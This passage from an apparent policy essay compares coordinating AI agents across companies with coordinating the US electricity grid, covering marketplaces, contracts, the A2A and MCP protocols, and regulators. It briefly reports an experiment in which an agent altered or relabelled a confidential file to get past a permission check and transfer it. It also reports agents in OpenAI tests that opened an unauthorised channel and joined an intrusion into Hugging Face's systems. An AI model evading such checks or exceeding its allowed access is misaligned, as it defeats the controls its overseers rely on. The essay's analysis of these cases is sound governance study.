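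Critics also fear how hosts would use stronger legal powers. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed by the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, which warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would deter journalism and research in the public interest. A site's owner may especially want to exclude journalists who use automated tools to study the site.

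In partial answer, hosts can fairly say that a commercial motive does not make a rule wrong, and that some of Amazon's complaints would matter at any shop. Amazon says, for example, that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Developers have commercial interests too. Meta hopes transaction fees from Muse's purchases will help cover the cost of running it, so letting Meta decide would hardly be neutral.

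Hosts can add that shoppers who dislike Amazon's rules can go to Walmart. This reply is good where several hosts compete but weak where one dominates. As with distributors, competition also means that a host with strict safety rules can lose business to a looser one.

### Where a host's control ends

A host's rules cover only what happens on its own site or network. 凤凰网 reports that when Muse failed to buy wiper blades from the car-parts retailer AutoZone, it waited 17 hours and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon. Amazon had banned Muse but could not stop it from sending a customer to Amazon's site.

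Agents could easily avoid a marketplace's rules by finishing their deal elsewhere. A purchasing agent might find a distributor through a marketplace that requires an end-use check, and the distributor's agent might then offer a discount for finishing the deal by email. The marketplace would see only an abandoned order. It could forbid such deals in its terms and refuse to help with disputes over them, which would deter companies that value its protection but do little to deter a buyer who wanted to avoid the check. A grid operator has more control because it can order cuts to the flows that overload its line.

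A single purchase can also involve several hosts. A retailer may allow an agent that the customer's bank, such as JPMorgan, forbids. Neither host has authority over the other, so their rules combine as the developers' rules did, and the stricter host's rules apply unless the agent can use another host.

A good marketplace would still be a large improvement for the solvent order. It could put the spending approval and the end-use check in separate fields, and accept an end-use certificate from a trusted body so that the manufacturer did not have to name its customer. It could also apply the 20-litre exemption to each buyer's total across all sellers, so that the second of the 100 small parcels would trigger a check.

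Even so, the marketplace could not make either agent trade, and the sale would still fail if developer A's rules excluded the certificate. A dishonest buyer could buy 20 litres from each of several marketplaces without a check, or more if it opened several accounts on each. A payment network might notice one company paying all of them, but its records would show how much the company paid, not how many litres it bought, and would not include bank transfers.

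## The view that neighbours should settle shared rules by agreement and protocol

On the third view, organisations keep their own rules and agree only on rules for their dealings with each other. The manufacturer and the distributor could trade solvent without a common safety policy, as long as they agreed on what an end-use check is, which of them carries it out and what proof the other receives.

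Agreements between companies address a weakness in each of the first two views. A developer can change only its own agent, and a marketplace loses control when two agents finish a deal by email, but a contract binds both companies wherever their agents meet. The people who write the contract know the work and suffer when it goes wrong. The companies also give up little. In a 2025 trial described by Reid and colleagues, 13 banks worked through the payments network Swift to improve fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customers' data.

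Contracts are difficult because every pair of companies would need its own. A protocol, a technical standard that anyone can adopt, avoids this because each company adopts it once. But a standard that suits every company will contain little about solvents. Grid operators wrote long contracts with their neighbours, while AI companies have put much of their public effort into protocols.

### How MISO and PJM came to agree

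The grid operators started coordinating partly under pressure from regulators. FERC's Order No. 888 of 1996, part of its effort to open the lines to competing sellers, called on grid operators to coordinate with their neighbours but let them decide how. Order No. 2000, three years later, made coordination compulsory. FERC's staff explain that operators could keep different practices but had to coordinate them so that the differences did not limit trade.

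MISO and PJM also had a more immediate problem. Some of the utilities that had wanted their own regional organisation were joining PJM instead, which would change the flows on both networks. FERC also wanted an end to "rate pancaking", in which a delivery across both regions paid each operator's transmission charge in turn. In 2004 it accepted a solution that removed those charges between the two regions and brought in Midwest ISO and PJM's *Joint Operating Agreement* (2003). (MISO was then called Midwest ISO.)

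That first version anticipated a merger of the two markets. It defined a "joint and common market" as a single portal for customers, followed by a single market under one tariff. In MISO and PJM's *Joint Operating Agreement* (2008), a later text that the operators have amended many times, the term means only "a group of initiatives" for reliability, low costs and joint planning. The two markets are still separate, and a contract written for the transition has governed the boundary between them for more than twenty years.

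The operators met less often about a common market after FERC decided in 2007 that they had satisfied its requirement for one, and they held no meetings on the subject in 2010 or 2011. In January 2011 they filed a settlement of two complaints by MISO and one by PJM, and agreed to a review of how they were applying the contract, according to Utilicast (2026), the firm they hired for the review. The meetings resumed in 2012, and FERC hosted one in 2015. This doesn't prove that the regulator's attention kept the two sides talking, but it is a reason to doubt that parties will maintain a signed agreement without outside pressure. No American regulator has comparable authority to make two AI developers coordinate.

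### What the agreement contains

Much of the contract covers information sharing. Each operator sends the other live data on which power stations are running, which lines are in service and which limits are constraining its market. It also shares its maintenance schedules and the next cheapest block of generation it could turn up or down. On request, it must report unplanned outages within 30 minutes of identifying them. The operators exchange detailed models of their networks once a year and send updates in between. A duty like the 30-minute rule would have helped in the server purchase described earlier, where the seller could not see that the buyer had lowered its agent's limit.

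To manage congestion, each operator accepts its neighbour's calculation of how much capacity is left on the neighbour's flowgates, and both keep to shares of that capacity set in advance. The contract also includes a procedure for relieving an overloaded flowgate from whichever side is cheaper. Under a similar clause, the manufacturer in the solvent sale would accept the distributor's judgement about which products need a check, but would not have to apply that judgement to its own sales.

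The planning rules show how two rulebooks can work side by side. When a company wants to connect a power station in PJM's region, PJM looks for MISO lines that would carry at least 3% of the station's output, or 10% for lines of 500 kilovolts and above. When the station is in MISO's region, MISO looks for PJM lines that would carry 5% of the output, 5 megawatts or 1% of the line's rating. The neighbour then studies the effect by its own criteria. If the neighbour's network needs reinforcing, the station can feed in only limited power until the work is finished.

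Each operator keeps its own threshold for its own lines but also has to run the other's test on its projects. The manufacturer could do the same by having its purchasing agent count its orders against the distributor's 20-litre exemption and report the second small parcel as part of a larger purchase. This would work even if the agent spread its orders over five distributors, because only the buyer can see the total. It depends on the buyer's honesty, though, whereas a grid operator can partly check its neighbour's honesty with its own meters.

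The contract also covers emergency energy and disputes. FERC's staff describe the emergency sections of such agreements as typically generic, with the operators promising to follow "good utility practice" and setting the terms of repayment for the power. PJM's similar agreement with New York's grid operator, NYISO, is part of NYISO's *Open Access Transmission Tariff* (2017). It obliges both sides to work to avoid an emergency and to try commercial remedies first. Their joint committee must make all decisions unanimously, according to a NYISO filing, so either side can block a change. MISO and PJM can use their own dispute procedure if, for example, they cannot agree on how to study a new power station.

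Other neighbours agreed on much less. In November 2025 FERC's staff compared eleven agreements from the eastern grid, chosen as examples.

| Provision | What it does | Agreements with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency energy | Lets an operator in trouble obtain power from its neighbour | 9 |
| Transmission loading relief | Refers to the traditional procedure for cutting transactions | 6 |
| Congestion management process | Sets out how to calculate flows on shared flowgates and when to act | 4 |
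| Market-to-market coordination | Relieves a flowgate from the cheaper side | 3 |
| Coordinated transaction scheduling | Schedules trades by comparing prices on both sides shortly before delivery | 3 |
| Reserve sharing | Pools spare generating capacity | 3 |

None of the eleven agreements has all six provisions. PJM's agreements with MISO and New York have five each, and four agreements have only one. The two that don't cover emergency energy are for reserve-sharing groups, so all eleven provide some kind of help in a shortage. Neighbours apparently find it easier to promise each other help than to agree on the everyday cost of each other's flows. AI companies might likewise start with something modest, such as agreeing whom to call when an agent misbehaves. Reid and colleagues propose a joint plan of this kind for data leaks.

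Without an agreement, operators on the western grid mostly deal with unscheduled flows by their own methods, so customers in similar positions can have deliveries cut for different reasons. A working group on the boundaries of a new western market began in 2023 and took on a widening range of problems. Members asked it to deal first with the barriers that would matter on the market's opening day, and by mid-2024 it had divided the problems into short-term and long-term items.

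### Two layers for agents

Reid and colleagues divide federated governance into an agreement layer, which is the contract, and an infrastructure layer, which is the shared technical systems. The contract covers the organisations' obligations, conditions on how they configure their agents, how liability is divided and how disputes are settled. The shared systems include the communication protocols and the software that enforces message formats.

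As a first safeguard in the solvent sale, the two companies would agree in writing, before any trading, on what terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment" mean. Just before the deal closes, each agent would send a structured acknowledgement of the terms, which people could review and software could compare for differences. A clearance period would follow, in which either company could still cancel. In case something went wrong, the companies would also have a dispute clause that names an arbitrator and specifies what evidence counts and which reading of the terms is authoritative. Without such a clause, each company could insist that its agent had acted correctly.

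Reid and colleagues offer these controls as options for organisations to consider. The clearance period would help most with the 100 small orders, which the purchasing agent placed to get same-day shipping. If every parcel waited a day, splitting the order would save no time, and the distributor could notice the pattern before anything left the warehouse. But the delay would also slow every honest customer's order, and a right to cancel does little good once a dangerous product has shipped.

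Another weakness of agreements is that the people who sign them are not always the people at risk, and better drafting cannot fix this. The manufacturer and the distributor could agree to drop the end-use check altogether, and both would save money. Reid and colleagues raise a related problem with agents that learn to keep prices high. Sellers gain at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to stop this unless the agreement obliges them to. FERC had to accept the operators' agreement, so an outside body had a chance to consider people who had not signed it. A private contract between two AI deployers usually gets no such review.

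### An order through Agent2Agent

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. A2A lets agents from different companies exchange messages and track a job without revealing how they work internally. Under version 1.0 of the specification, the solvent order would go roughly as follows.

The purchasing agent first has to find the sales agent. The distributor publishes an "agent card", a file usually kept at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's name, provider, web address, skills, accepted formats and supported login methods. The distributor can sign the card cryptographically so that others can detect tampering. A signature shows who issued the card but not whether the agent behaves as described.

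The next step is authentication, which establishes who is calling. The manufacturer gets its credentials outside the protocol, perhaps when it opens an account, and its agent sends them with each request. A2A uses ordinary web methods, such as secret keys or OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without handing over a password. It leaves authorisation, the decision about what the caller may do, to the distributor's server and policies.

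The purchasing agent then sends its order as a message, and the sales agent can answer at once or open a task. A task starts as "submitted", moves to "working" and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". It can also pause as "input required" or as "auth required", which means the agent needs further credentials. The sales agent could use "input required" to ask who will receive the solvent. If the purchasing agent replied that it could not disclose its customer, the sales agent could reject the task and attach an explanation.

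So the two agents can conduct their whole dispute over rules through A2A, but the protocol does not resolve it. It doesn't require the sales agent to ask about the end use, and it doesn't define what would count as an answer. The grid's procedure for sending power from one control area to another goes further, because it includes a safety check by the receiving side, whoever the two parties are. The request specifies the route, the receiving area's operator confirms that the delivery will not endanger reliability, and an electronic tag then records the transaction.

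The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how an AI application connects to the tools and data it uses. A distributor could offer its ordering system as an MCP tool without having a sales agent. The table compares what the two protocols let a company express.

| What a company might need to express | A2A 1.0 | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| A safety rule | **No dedicated field.** Free text in the agent card | **No dedicated field.** Free text in the tool's description, and optional hints, such as whether the tool can destroy data |
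| The reason for a refusal | **Partly.** A "rejected" state and an optional message, with no standard list of reasons | **Partly.** An error flag and an explanation in text |
| A check that must come first | **Partly.** A pause for more input or credentials, or a required extension | **Partly.** Input fields that the caller must fill in |

Free text is more useful here than it was in older protocols, because a language model can read "we do not sell this product without an end-use statement" and act on it. However, ordinary software cannot reliably enforce such a sentence, and under the developers' published rules an outsider's text is only information to weigh. Under the MCP specification, applications should not trust a tool's hints unless they trust the server that supplies them. People also write a smaller share of this text than they did. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI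 Security Institute that found the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

### Who might add the missing rules

Extensions to A2A could fill much of the gap. An extension is a published addition to the protocol, and an agent card can mark it as required, so that the server rejects callers that do not support it. A chemical trade association could write one with fields for the product, quantity, end use and certificate. Google did something similar for payments in September 2025 with its Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed records show what the user approved. Like the card networks' schemes, this protocol covers the spending but not the end use. A required extension also guarantees only that the other agent declares support for it, and that agent could still fill in the fields carelessly or falsely.

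Standards bodies have focused on identity and permission. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on how automated visitors can prove to a website who they are. Individual drafts submitted there adapt OAuth to agents that act for a user. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, alongside work on identifying agents and controlling what they can access. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a community group is discussing how agents find, identify and work with one another, although such groups cannot issue official W3C standards. This work would help the distributor confirm that it was dealing with the manufacturer's agent. Rules about what the agent may buy would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from the industries that know the products.

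In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion published a joint letter on sharing information between AI tools. The group, Interoperable Context (2026), commits its members to supporting common standards so that customers can move their documents, instructions and "skills" from one agent to another. The letter contains no commitment on safety, and it allows some things to stay private, including conversation histories and proprietary information about models. The plan could still help deployers with their own rules, because a company that switched agents could take along an instruction never to name its customers. However, the new agent might interpret the instruction differently, and the distributor on the other side would not see it.

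Reid and colleagues warn that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, and that no one is clearly responsible for connecting their identity systems. The electricity industry has a way to prevent this. The North American Energy Standards Board, an industry body, drafts business standards, and FERC can then write them into its regulations, which makes them compulsory for the utilities it regulates. But the process is slow. Two western reliability coordinators proposed a better method for handling unscheduled flows in September 2024, and more than a year later the proposal was still awaiting final approval within the industry body. No regulator makes A2A compulsory in this way, so companies can adopt, alter or ignore it.

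### The same word with two meanings

The most basic objection to shared formats is that two agents can use the same field and mean different things by it. Software can check that the order form's "authorised" field contains a yes or a no, but it cannot detect that the manufacturer means the spending is authorised while the distributor means the end use is. Reid and colleagues call this the primary limitation of enforcing a common message format. A2A adds a third meaning, that the server permits the caller's request. The purchasing agent could therefore have the server's permission and the manufacturer's authorisation to spend even though nobody had checked the end use.

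Acknowledging terms does not help if both agents send back the same word. The acknowledgement would have to spell the terms out, for example "the buyer's manager has approved the spending; the buyer has not checked the end use". The distributor's agent could then see that the missing end-use check did not meet its rule. Separate fields for the two approvals would also show this and would be easier for software to check. But somebody has to notice that a word has two meanings before they can split it, and they have no reason to look if the failure produces no error.

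The agreement between the grid operators MISO and PJM defines more than 70 terms. Some of the definitions translate between the two rulebooks, so neither operator had to rename anything. For instance, a "generation resource" is anything called a generation capacity resource in PJM's documents, or a generation resource or capacity resource in MISO's. "Balancing authority", the body that keeps supply and demand matched in an area, can also refer to a smaller local body on MISO's side. Similarly, a supply contract could define an end-use check as either the distributor's own procedure or a named certificate that the manufacturer already uses.

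This approach works best for things that both sides can measure or look up, such as megawatts or litres. A phrase such as "ordinary industrial use" requires judgement, and no list of definitions will cover every case. Where the operators' agreement leaves a technical term undefined, its meaning depends on industry custom and good utility practice. Engineers on both sides learned these in the same profession, but agents have no such profession yet. Models trained on much of the same public text may agree about ordinary cases, such as a coatings company buying solvent. They are more likely to disagree about borderline cases, where their developers' training and their deployers' instructions matter more. A dishonest buyer could also exploit the ambiguity by looking for a word that its own agent can truthfully say and the seller's agent will misread.

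## The view that one coordinator with binding powers should decide

The fourth answer is to give one body the power to decide, even when some companies object. In the solvent trade, this coordinator could define an end-use check, require every distributor's agent to carry one out, and settle the conflict between B's check and A's privacy rule. Its decisions would bind even companies that declined to sign an agreement.

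### What a coordinator could add

If every pair of n companies needs an agreement, they need n(n−1)/2 agreements, or 4,950 for a hundred companies. With a coordinator, a hundred companies need only a hundred relationships. Some joint actions involve three companies, such as a manufacturer, a distributor and a haulier, and a contract between two of them does not bind the third. A hundred companies can form 161,700 groups of three.

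These figures overstate the problem, since most companies never trade with most others. A marketplace's terms or a shared protocol can also cut the number to one per company. A coordinator's other advantages are harder to get without one. It could stop two companies from dropping a safety check that costs them money and protects only outsiders. It could also see more than any marketplace. If every distributor reported its solvent sales, the coordinator could add up a buyer's small orders across all sellers and marketplaces, including deals the agents finished by email.

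The coordinator need not specialise in AI. In many countries, laws on chemicals used to make illegal drugs require sellers to keep records and report suspicious orders, whether a person or an agent takes the order. But someone has to decide in advance which products to track, and companies have to hand over commercially sensitive records. These requirements are easier to justify for a few dangerous chemicals than for everything an agent might buy.

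### Binding powers on the grid

A reliability coordinator oversees a wider area than any single transmission operator. It calculates the limits beyond which one failure could set off others across the grid, and it can request changes to deliveries that buyers and sellers have already scheduled. Even this authority, the highest on the grid, is divided among neighbouring coordinators. FERC's staff count two coordinators in the western grid, RC West and SPP's. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, operates RC West.

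FERC's Order No. 2000 of 1999 gave each regional transmission organization exclusive authority over the short-term reliability of its own grid, including confirming and carrying out schedules for power that crossed its borders. It also required each organization to coordinate with every adjacent region, including those without such an organization. However, FERC let utilities decide whether to join one, and many in the West and the South-east never did.

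FERC refused the Alliance plan, under which nine utilities would have formed their own region between MISO and PJM. It could do so because it had authority over everyone involved, whereas a neighbour could only have objected. FERC had less success with the common market it then ordered MISO and PJM to build.

Compliance with the electricity industry's reliability standards was largely voluntary until Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The Act let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write mandatory standards and penalise violations. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the successor to the body that had written the voluntary standards. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. NERC drafts each standard with the industry,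 and FERC can approve it or send it back.

These standards also bind government-owned utilities, over which FERC otherwise has limited power. They do not tell a utility which market to join. American law put the rules meant to keep failures from spreading under one authority but left much of the commercial side voluntary. AI agents could be governed in a similar way, with binding rules for a few dangerous joint actions and private agreements for the rest.

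### Two markets in the West

Western utilities are now making that commercial choice, and they are splitting between two markets although several analyses favour a single one. Much of the region already shares CAISO's real-time market, which balances supply and demand close to the moment of use. *Managing Seams* (Doying, 2025) cites the operators' own estimates that the West's real-time markets have saved $7.5 billion since 2014. The next step is a day-ahead market, which schedules power stations a day before they run. CAISO offers the Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM) and SPP offers Markets+.

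Two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, commissioned Aurora Energy Research to estimate the cost of the split. As Bueno and Gomanie (2026) report in *Market boundaries matter*, Aurora modelled the western grid in 2032 with the same power stations and demand in every scenario. It estimated how badly trade across a seam between markets might work by measuring how often power in the East flowed from an expensive market into a cheaper one.

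| Arrangement in 2032 | Yearly cost of the western system |
|---|---|
| One market | $17.44 billion |
| Several markets, well coordinated | $18.62 billion |
| Several markets, badly coordinated | $19.46 billion |

Good coordination would recover about two fifths of the difference between the worst case and a single market. The remaining $1.19 billion a year is the estimated cost of having separate markets, even when they coordinate well. The groups that paid for the study support closer integration, but the model leaves out some costs of separation, such as paying the staff and lawyers who negotiate agreements between markets.

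Geography makes separation harder. Doying points out that Markets+ would consist of two parts, in the North-west and the South-west, with no transmission line between them. A seller sending power from one to the other would have to export it from Markets+, import it into EDAM, export it again and import it back into Markets+, paying for transmission at each step. FERC had never before accepted a market in separate pieces, and it had refused the Alliance plan partly because of seams, but it approved the rules of both western markets.

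#### Why Bonneville chose the smaller market

The most important undecided participant was the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from dams in the Pacific Northwest and owns much of the region's transmission. In March 2025 it proposed joining Markets+, though it accepted that EDAM might bring greater financial benefits, according to Utility Dive. The Bonneville Power Administration (2025) said Markets+ had independent governance, uniform requirements for members to secure enough generating capacity, better treatment of greenhouse gases, and a way of sharing congestion revenue that encouraged investment in transmission. The agency confirmed its choice in May.

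Governance mattered because California's governor appoints CAISO's board, subject to state senate confirmation. The board has delegated most decisions about the regional markets to a body that the region appoints, but the same staff serve both. Travis Kavulla, who became Bonneville's administrator in June 2026, explained the concern in a letter of 3 September that the American Public Power Association quotes. He wrote that in a shortage, a California politician could direct appointees to override the normal procedures, or officials could subtly favour local participants. He added that the problem was not unique to California, and that operators across the country had treated their rules lightly when consistency mattered most.

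Kavulla is nevertheless reconsidering the choice. EDAM's members generate an average of 39 gigawatts, against 19 in Markets+. Bonneville borders 18 other balancing authorities, and in many places its lines run through the territory of utilities that plan to join EDAM. Where members of both markets have rights to use those lines, Bonneville might have to withhold some capacity from the market to keep the lines within safe limits, leaving idle capacity that a shared market could use.

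His letter set five conditions for joining EDAM, covering an independent board, the workforce and its location, a strong role for the market's users, protection against unilateral action by a state, and support for reliable investment. A change in California law had already made some of this possible by letting CAISO take part in markets governed by an independent regional body. Supporters incorporated such a body, the Regional Organization for Western Energy (ROWE), in December 2025. Its board is independent of both the states and the grid operators, according to Riedl (2026), in *A New Energy Governance Structure Is Coming to Western U.S. Markets*.

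On 1 December 2026, ROWE and CAISO published a concept for dividing the work, described in California ISO's *ROWE and CAISO announce conceptual framework for independent regional market governance*. ROWE would have sole authority over the regional market's rules, and CAISO would run the market on ROWE's behalf. CAISO's board would keep control of its own grid. This division addresses the complaint about who writes the rules better than the complaint about staff, because CAISO would still supply the expertise in market design.

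#### Where things stood in December 2026

EDAM opened on 1 May 2026. *Oregonians Could Pay Less for Electricity* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the utility PacifiCorp attributed $5.42 million in gross benefits to it by the end of July. Another utility, BHE Montana, signed up in August, according to *Montana power company to join California's new Western energy market* (Baustin, 2026). Markets+ was still in development. ROWE expects to take over the governance of CAISO's regional markets in 2028, according to Advanced Energy United's *Kicking off the Western Energy World Cup*. The Bonneville Power Administration promised a draft decision before the end of 2026 and had left open EDAM, Markets+, its present arrangements and some other approach.

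Agreements for the new seam developed more slowly than the markets. In November 2025, FERC's staff found that the West had no cohesive, binding framework for coordinating transmission. Eleven months later, Bueno and Gomanie still described a complicated set of separate agreements between the region's balancing authorities.

Bonneville accepted a likely financial loss to avoid rules that another state's appointees might change in a crisis. AI developers would have similar reasons for caution. A is unlikely to accept a coordinator whose staff work for B, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to accept one that the American president appoints. Financial benefits alone may not persuade them, but the fact that Bonneville reconsidered suggests that opposition can weaken when a coordinator gives up some control.

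### Who could coordinate AI agents

No existing body has powers over AI agents comparable to those of FERC or NERC over the grid. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), which the administration signed with AI companies in September 2026, is voluntary, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Both measures concern each company's own controls, so an auditor could confirm that A and B each enforce their own rules without noticing that the rules conflict.

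NIST cannot compel anyone to adopt its standards for agents, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also voluntary. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, keep people accountable for it and test its technical controls.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, including on foreign companies that sell into the EU. The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. That last power is a strong sanction against a dangerous model, but the solvent sale requires a decision about which of two reasonable rules takes precedence.

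| Measure | Binding? | What it could do for the solvent sale |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Have auditors examine each developer's own controls |
| NIST's agent standards | No | Help the distributor identify the buyer's agent |
| Singapore's framework | No | Advise both companies on limits and human approval |
| EU AI Act | **Yes** | Restrict an unsafe model, without settling which company's rule prevails |

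A government that wanted a coordinator could copy the arrangement between NERC and FERC for the electric grid. An industry body would draft rules for joint actions, such as what counts as an end-use check, and a public regulator would approve and enforce them. The regulator would need new legal powers, and the industry would need to agree on who belonged to it. Agreeing on membership would be harder than listing grid operators, because anyone who can rent a model can deploy an agent.

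### Designing an institution for agents

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to scientific journals run for and by AI agents. Several would also suit a coordinator. Responsibility should rest with an identifiable person or organisation, because an operator can copy or replace an agent to escape a penalty aimed at the agent. Whoever exercises authority should record the reasons for each decision and allow an independent appeal. Jobs that call for different standards of judgement should go to different bodies, much as ROWE would write the western market's rules while CAISO ran the market.

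Törnberg does not assume that these principles will work for agents, and proposes tests in which matched groups of agents work under different rules. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. A planning agent held a confidential file belonging to one organisation, Alpha. It could give the work to a specialist inside Alpha or to a more rewarding one at another organisation, Beta. Sending the file to Beta required approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive content. The study ran 384 trials of each of six arrangements.

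| Arrangement | Trials with a forbidden transfer |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Software that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Software that checks the original permission and any authorised changes | 0 |

In all 22 failures of the simpler software, the agent had first altered the file and so changed its visible permission, although nobody had lifted the restriction. In one trial it did this just by relabelling the file. The better software blocked forbidden attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the work by a permitted route.

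A coordinator that enforced its rules by reading the "authorised" field on an order form would have the same weakness as the simpler software. It would need a record of who had approved what, and a rule about who could change that record. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether central enforcement is necessary. The written rule also prevented every forbidden transfer, but one model made all the decisions in each trial, so the study did not test agents from rival developers. It also did not include a dishonest company that told its agent to ignore the rule, which is the case where outside enforcement matters most.

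### Capture, error and competition law

Companies that a coordinator regulates may come to control it. Riedl notes that most organisations running American power markets give utilities' views far more weight than other people's. A coordinator for AI agents would depend on the largest developers for information and technical staff. Those developers might favour elaborate checks that smaller rivals could not afford. Törnberg's records and appeals would help outsiders challenge rules requiring such checks, though he warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias unless the people who hear them are truly independent.

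A coordinator's mistakes also spread further than anyone else's. If it set the exemption for small solvent orders at 200 litres instead of 20, every distributor could adopt the same mistake. If distributors set their own rules, some would probably choose a lower figure. The coordinator could reduce this risk by setting only a minimum standard and letting companies be stricter, but this would work only if stricter companies did not lose too much business to the others. It could also leave decisions about individual sales to the companies, so that trade would continue if its own systems failed.

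Authority over every agent does not guarantee control of them. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate, although the company intended them to work in isolation. Törnberg recounts that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI needed no one else's consent to change the rules for all of them or switch them off. A coordinator between companies would usually see less of the agents than OpenAI could.

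Competition law is a particular problem for private coordinators. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If five distributors agreed through a trade body not to sell to any buyer without the body's certificate, a rejected buyer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. They would have a better defence if the certificate served a clear safety purpose, any qualified buyer could get one, and the body stayed out of pricing. A law requiring the certificate would reduce the risk further, because the distributors would be refusing buyers to comply with that law, not because they had agreed to do so.

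### Where a coordinator's territory ends

A coordinator can remove the seams inside its territory but still has one at its edge. The western grid extends into British Columbia and Alberta, where FERC has no authority, so Doying recommends that reliability coordinators on both sides of the border review their agreements and consider new ones.

AI agents cross borders more easily than electricity does. A manufacturer in Germany can buy solvent from a distributor in Singapore through agents from American and Chinese developers, and all four governments could claim some authority over the sale. If 20 countries each appointed a coordinator, the coordinators would need up to 190 agreements with one another. That is far fewer than their companies would need, but each agreement would require two governments to accept limits on their own rules. Until they did, a buyer who faced a strict check in one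 country could look for a seller in another.

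## Can every agent follow its own rules while the joint action causes harm?

Separate rulebooks are enough if agents can cause joint harm only when one of them breaks a rule. Each developer and deployer would only need to write good rules and make sure its own agent followed them, without a host, an agreement or a coordinator. The 100 small solvent orders suggest that harm is possible without a broken rule, but that example is invented. The electricity grid provides two cases, one that anyone can check with arithmetic and one that a regulator investigated. The evidence from AI agents is newer and weaker.

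### Ninety megawatts through a triangle

Suppose three identical lines connect three grid areas, North, South and East, in a triangle. A power station in North sells 90 megawatts (MW) to a customer in South, and the contract specifies the direct line from North to South.

The power can also reach South through East. That route consists of two identical lines end to end, so it has twice the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of the direct line. Power on parallel lines divides in inverse proportion to their impedance, according to PJM's training slides, *Power Flow on AC Transmission Lines* (2025). The direct line therefore carries twice as much as the detour, so 60 of the 90 MW flows directly and 30 MW flows through East. Manz's *Electric Transmission 201* works through a three-point network with the same split.

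East's line to South has a limit of 100 MW and already carries 80. The sale raises the flow to 110, which makes the line overheat and sag. The buyer and seller kept to their contract, and the line named in the contract had spare capacity, but they overloaded a line in East, which had no part in the sale.

A sale of up to 60 MW would have been safe, because only a third of it would have crossed East's line. But the buyer and seller could work this out only if they knew what the line was already carrying, which changes with everyone else's sales. It may also be impossible to say which sale is at fault. Three separate 30 MW sales would overload the line just as one 90 MW sale does, although any two of them would be safe.

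A rule against using a neighbour's lines would not help, because it would ban almost every sale on a connected network, including useful ones. For example, if South sold 90 MW to North instead, the flow on East's line would fall from 80 MW to 50 MW.

Hogan (1990), in *Contract Networks for Electric Power Transmission*, called the named route "the fiction of the contract path". He wrote that utilities had long shared the grid's costs through informal agreements within a small club, and that long-distance sales and new companies were straining those agreements.

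The comparison with AI agents is limited because nobody can calculate what a buyer will do with 2,000 litres of solvent in the way that an engineer with a model of the network can calculate the spillover before the sale. The spillover is calculable because physics fixes the two-to-one split.

### The long way round Lake Erie

No transmission line crosses Lake Erie, so power moving between the regions around it splits and flows both ways around the lake. In the first half of 2008, traders bought power in New York and scheduled it to PJM by the long route, through Ontario and MISO, although New York and PJM share a border. According to FERC's *Order Authorizing Public Disclosure of Enforcement Staff Report* (2009), nine companies did this, scheduling about 4 million megawatt-hours between December 2007 and July 2008.

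The long route was profitable because the markets set their border prices differently. In the summer of 2007 New York's operator, NYISO, changed how it priced power at the PJM border. The change unintentionally made power much cheaper at the Ontario border than at the PJM border when New York's own lines were congested. PJM paid the same price for power from New York whichever route the trader had scheduled. One benefit of MISO and PJM's cooperation in 2004, the end of double transmission charges between them, had also made the long route cheaper.

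On 20 May 2008, for example, one trader scheduled 400 MW for 24 hours. The trader paid about $34 per megawatt-hour in New York and received about $68 in PJM. After paying its costs along the way and a share of New York's system charges, it made about $41,000. On the direct route, it would have paid about $76 in New York and lost nearly $159,000 before those system charges.

Most of the power did not follow its scheduled route. NYISO calculated that about 80% of the power scheduled between New York and PJM flowed straight across their shared border, and about 20% went round the lake. The difference between the scheduled and actual flows added to the clockwise loop flow, which worsens congestion inside New York. To keep its lines within their limits, NYISO had to change which power stations ran, and it recovered the extra cost through a general charge on customers.

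#### What it cost

NYISO put the cost of the roundabout schedules at $94.8 million, or $40.7 million if it counted only the changes in generation. Senator Charles Schumer of New York estimated $240 million to $290 million, according to Bracewell's *FERC Authorizes NYISO to Halt Circuitous Scheduling Around Lake Erie*. FERC's staff thought the true figure might be well below even NYISO's. The price of natural gas had risen 60% in a year, which made every change in generation more expensive, and line outages had also added costs.

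The schedules were only part of the cause. The loop flow had turned clockwise in the last ten days of December 2007, when nobody was using the long route, and NYISO never found out why. It turned clockwise again in March 2009, after NYISO had banned the route.

#### What the regulator found

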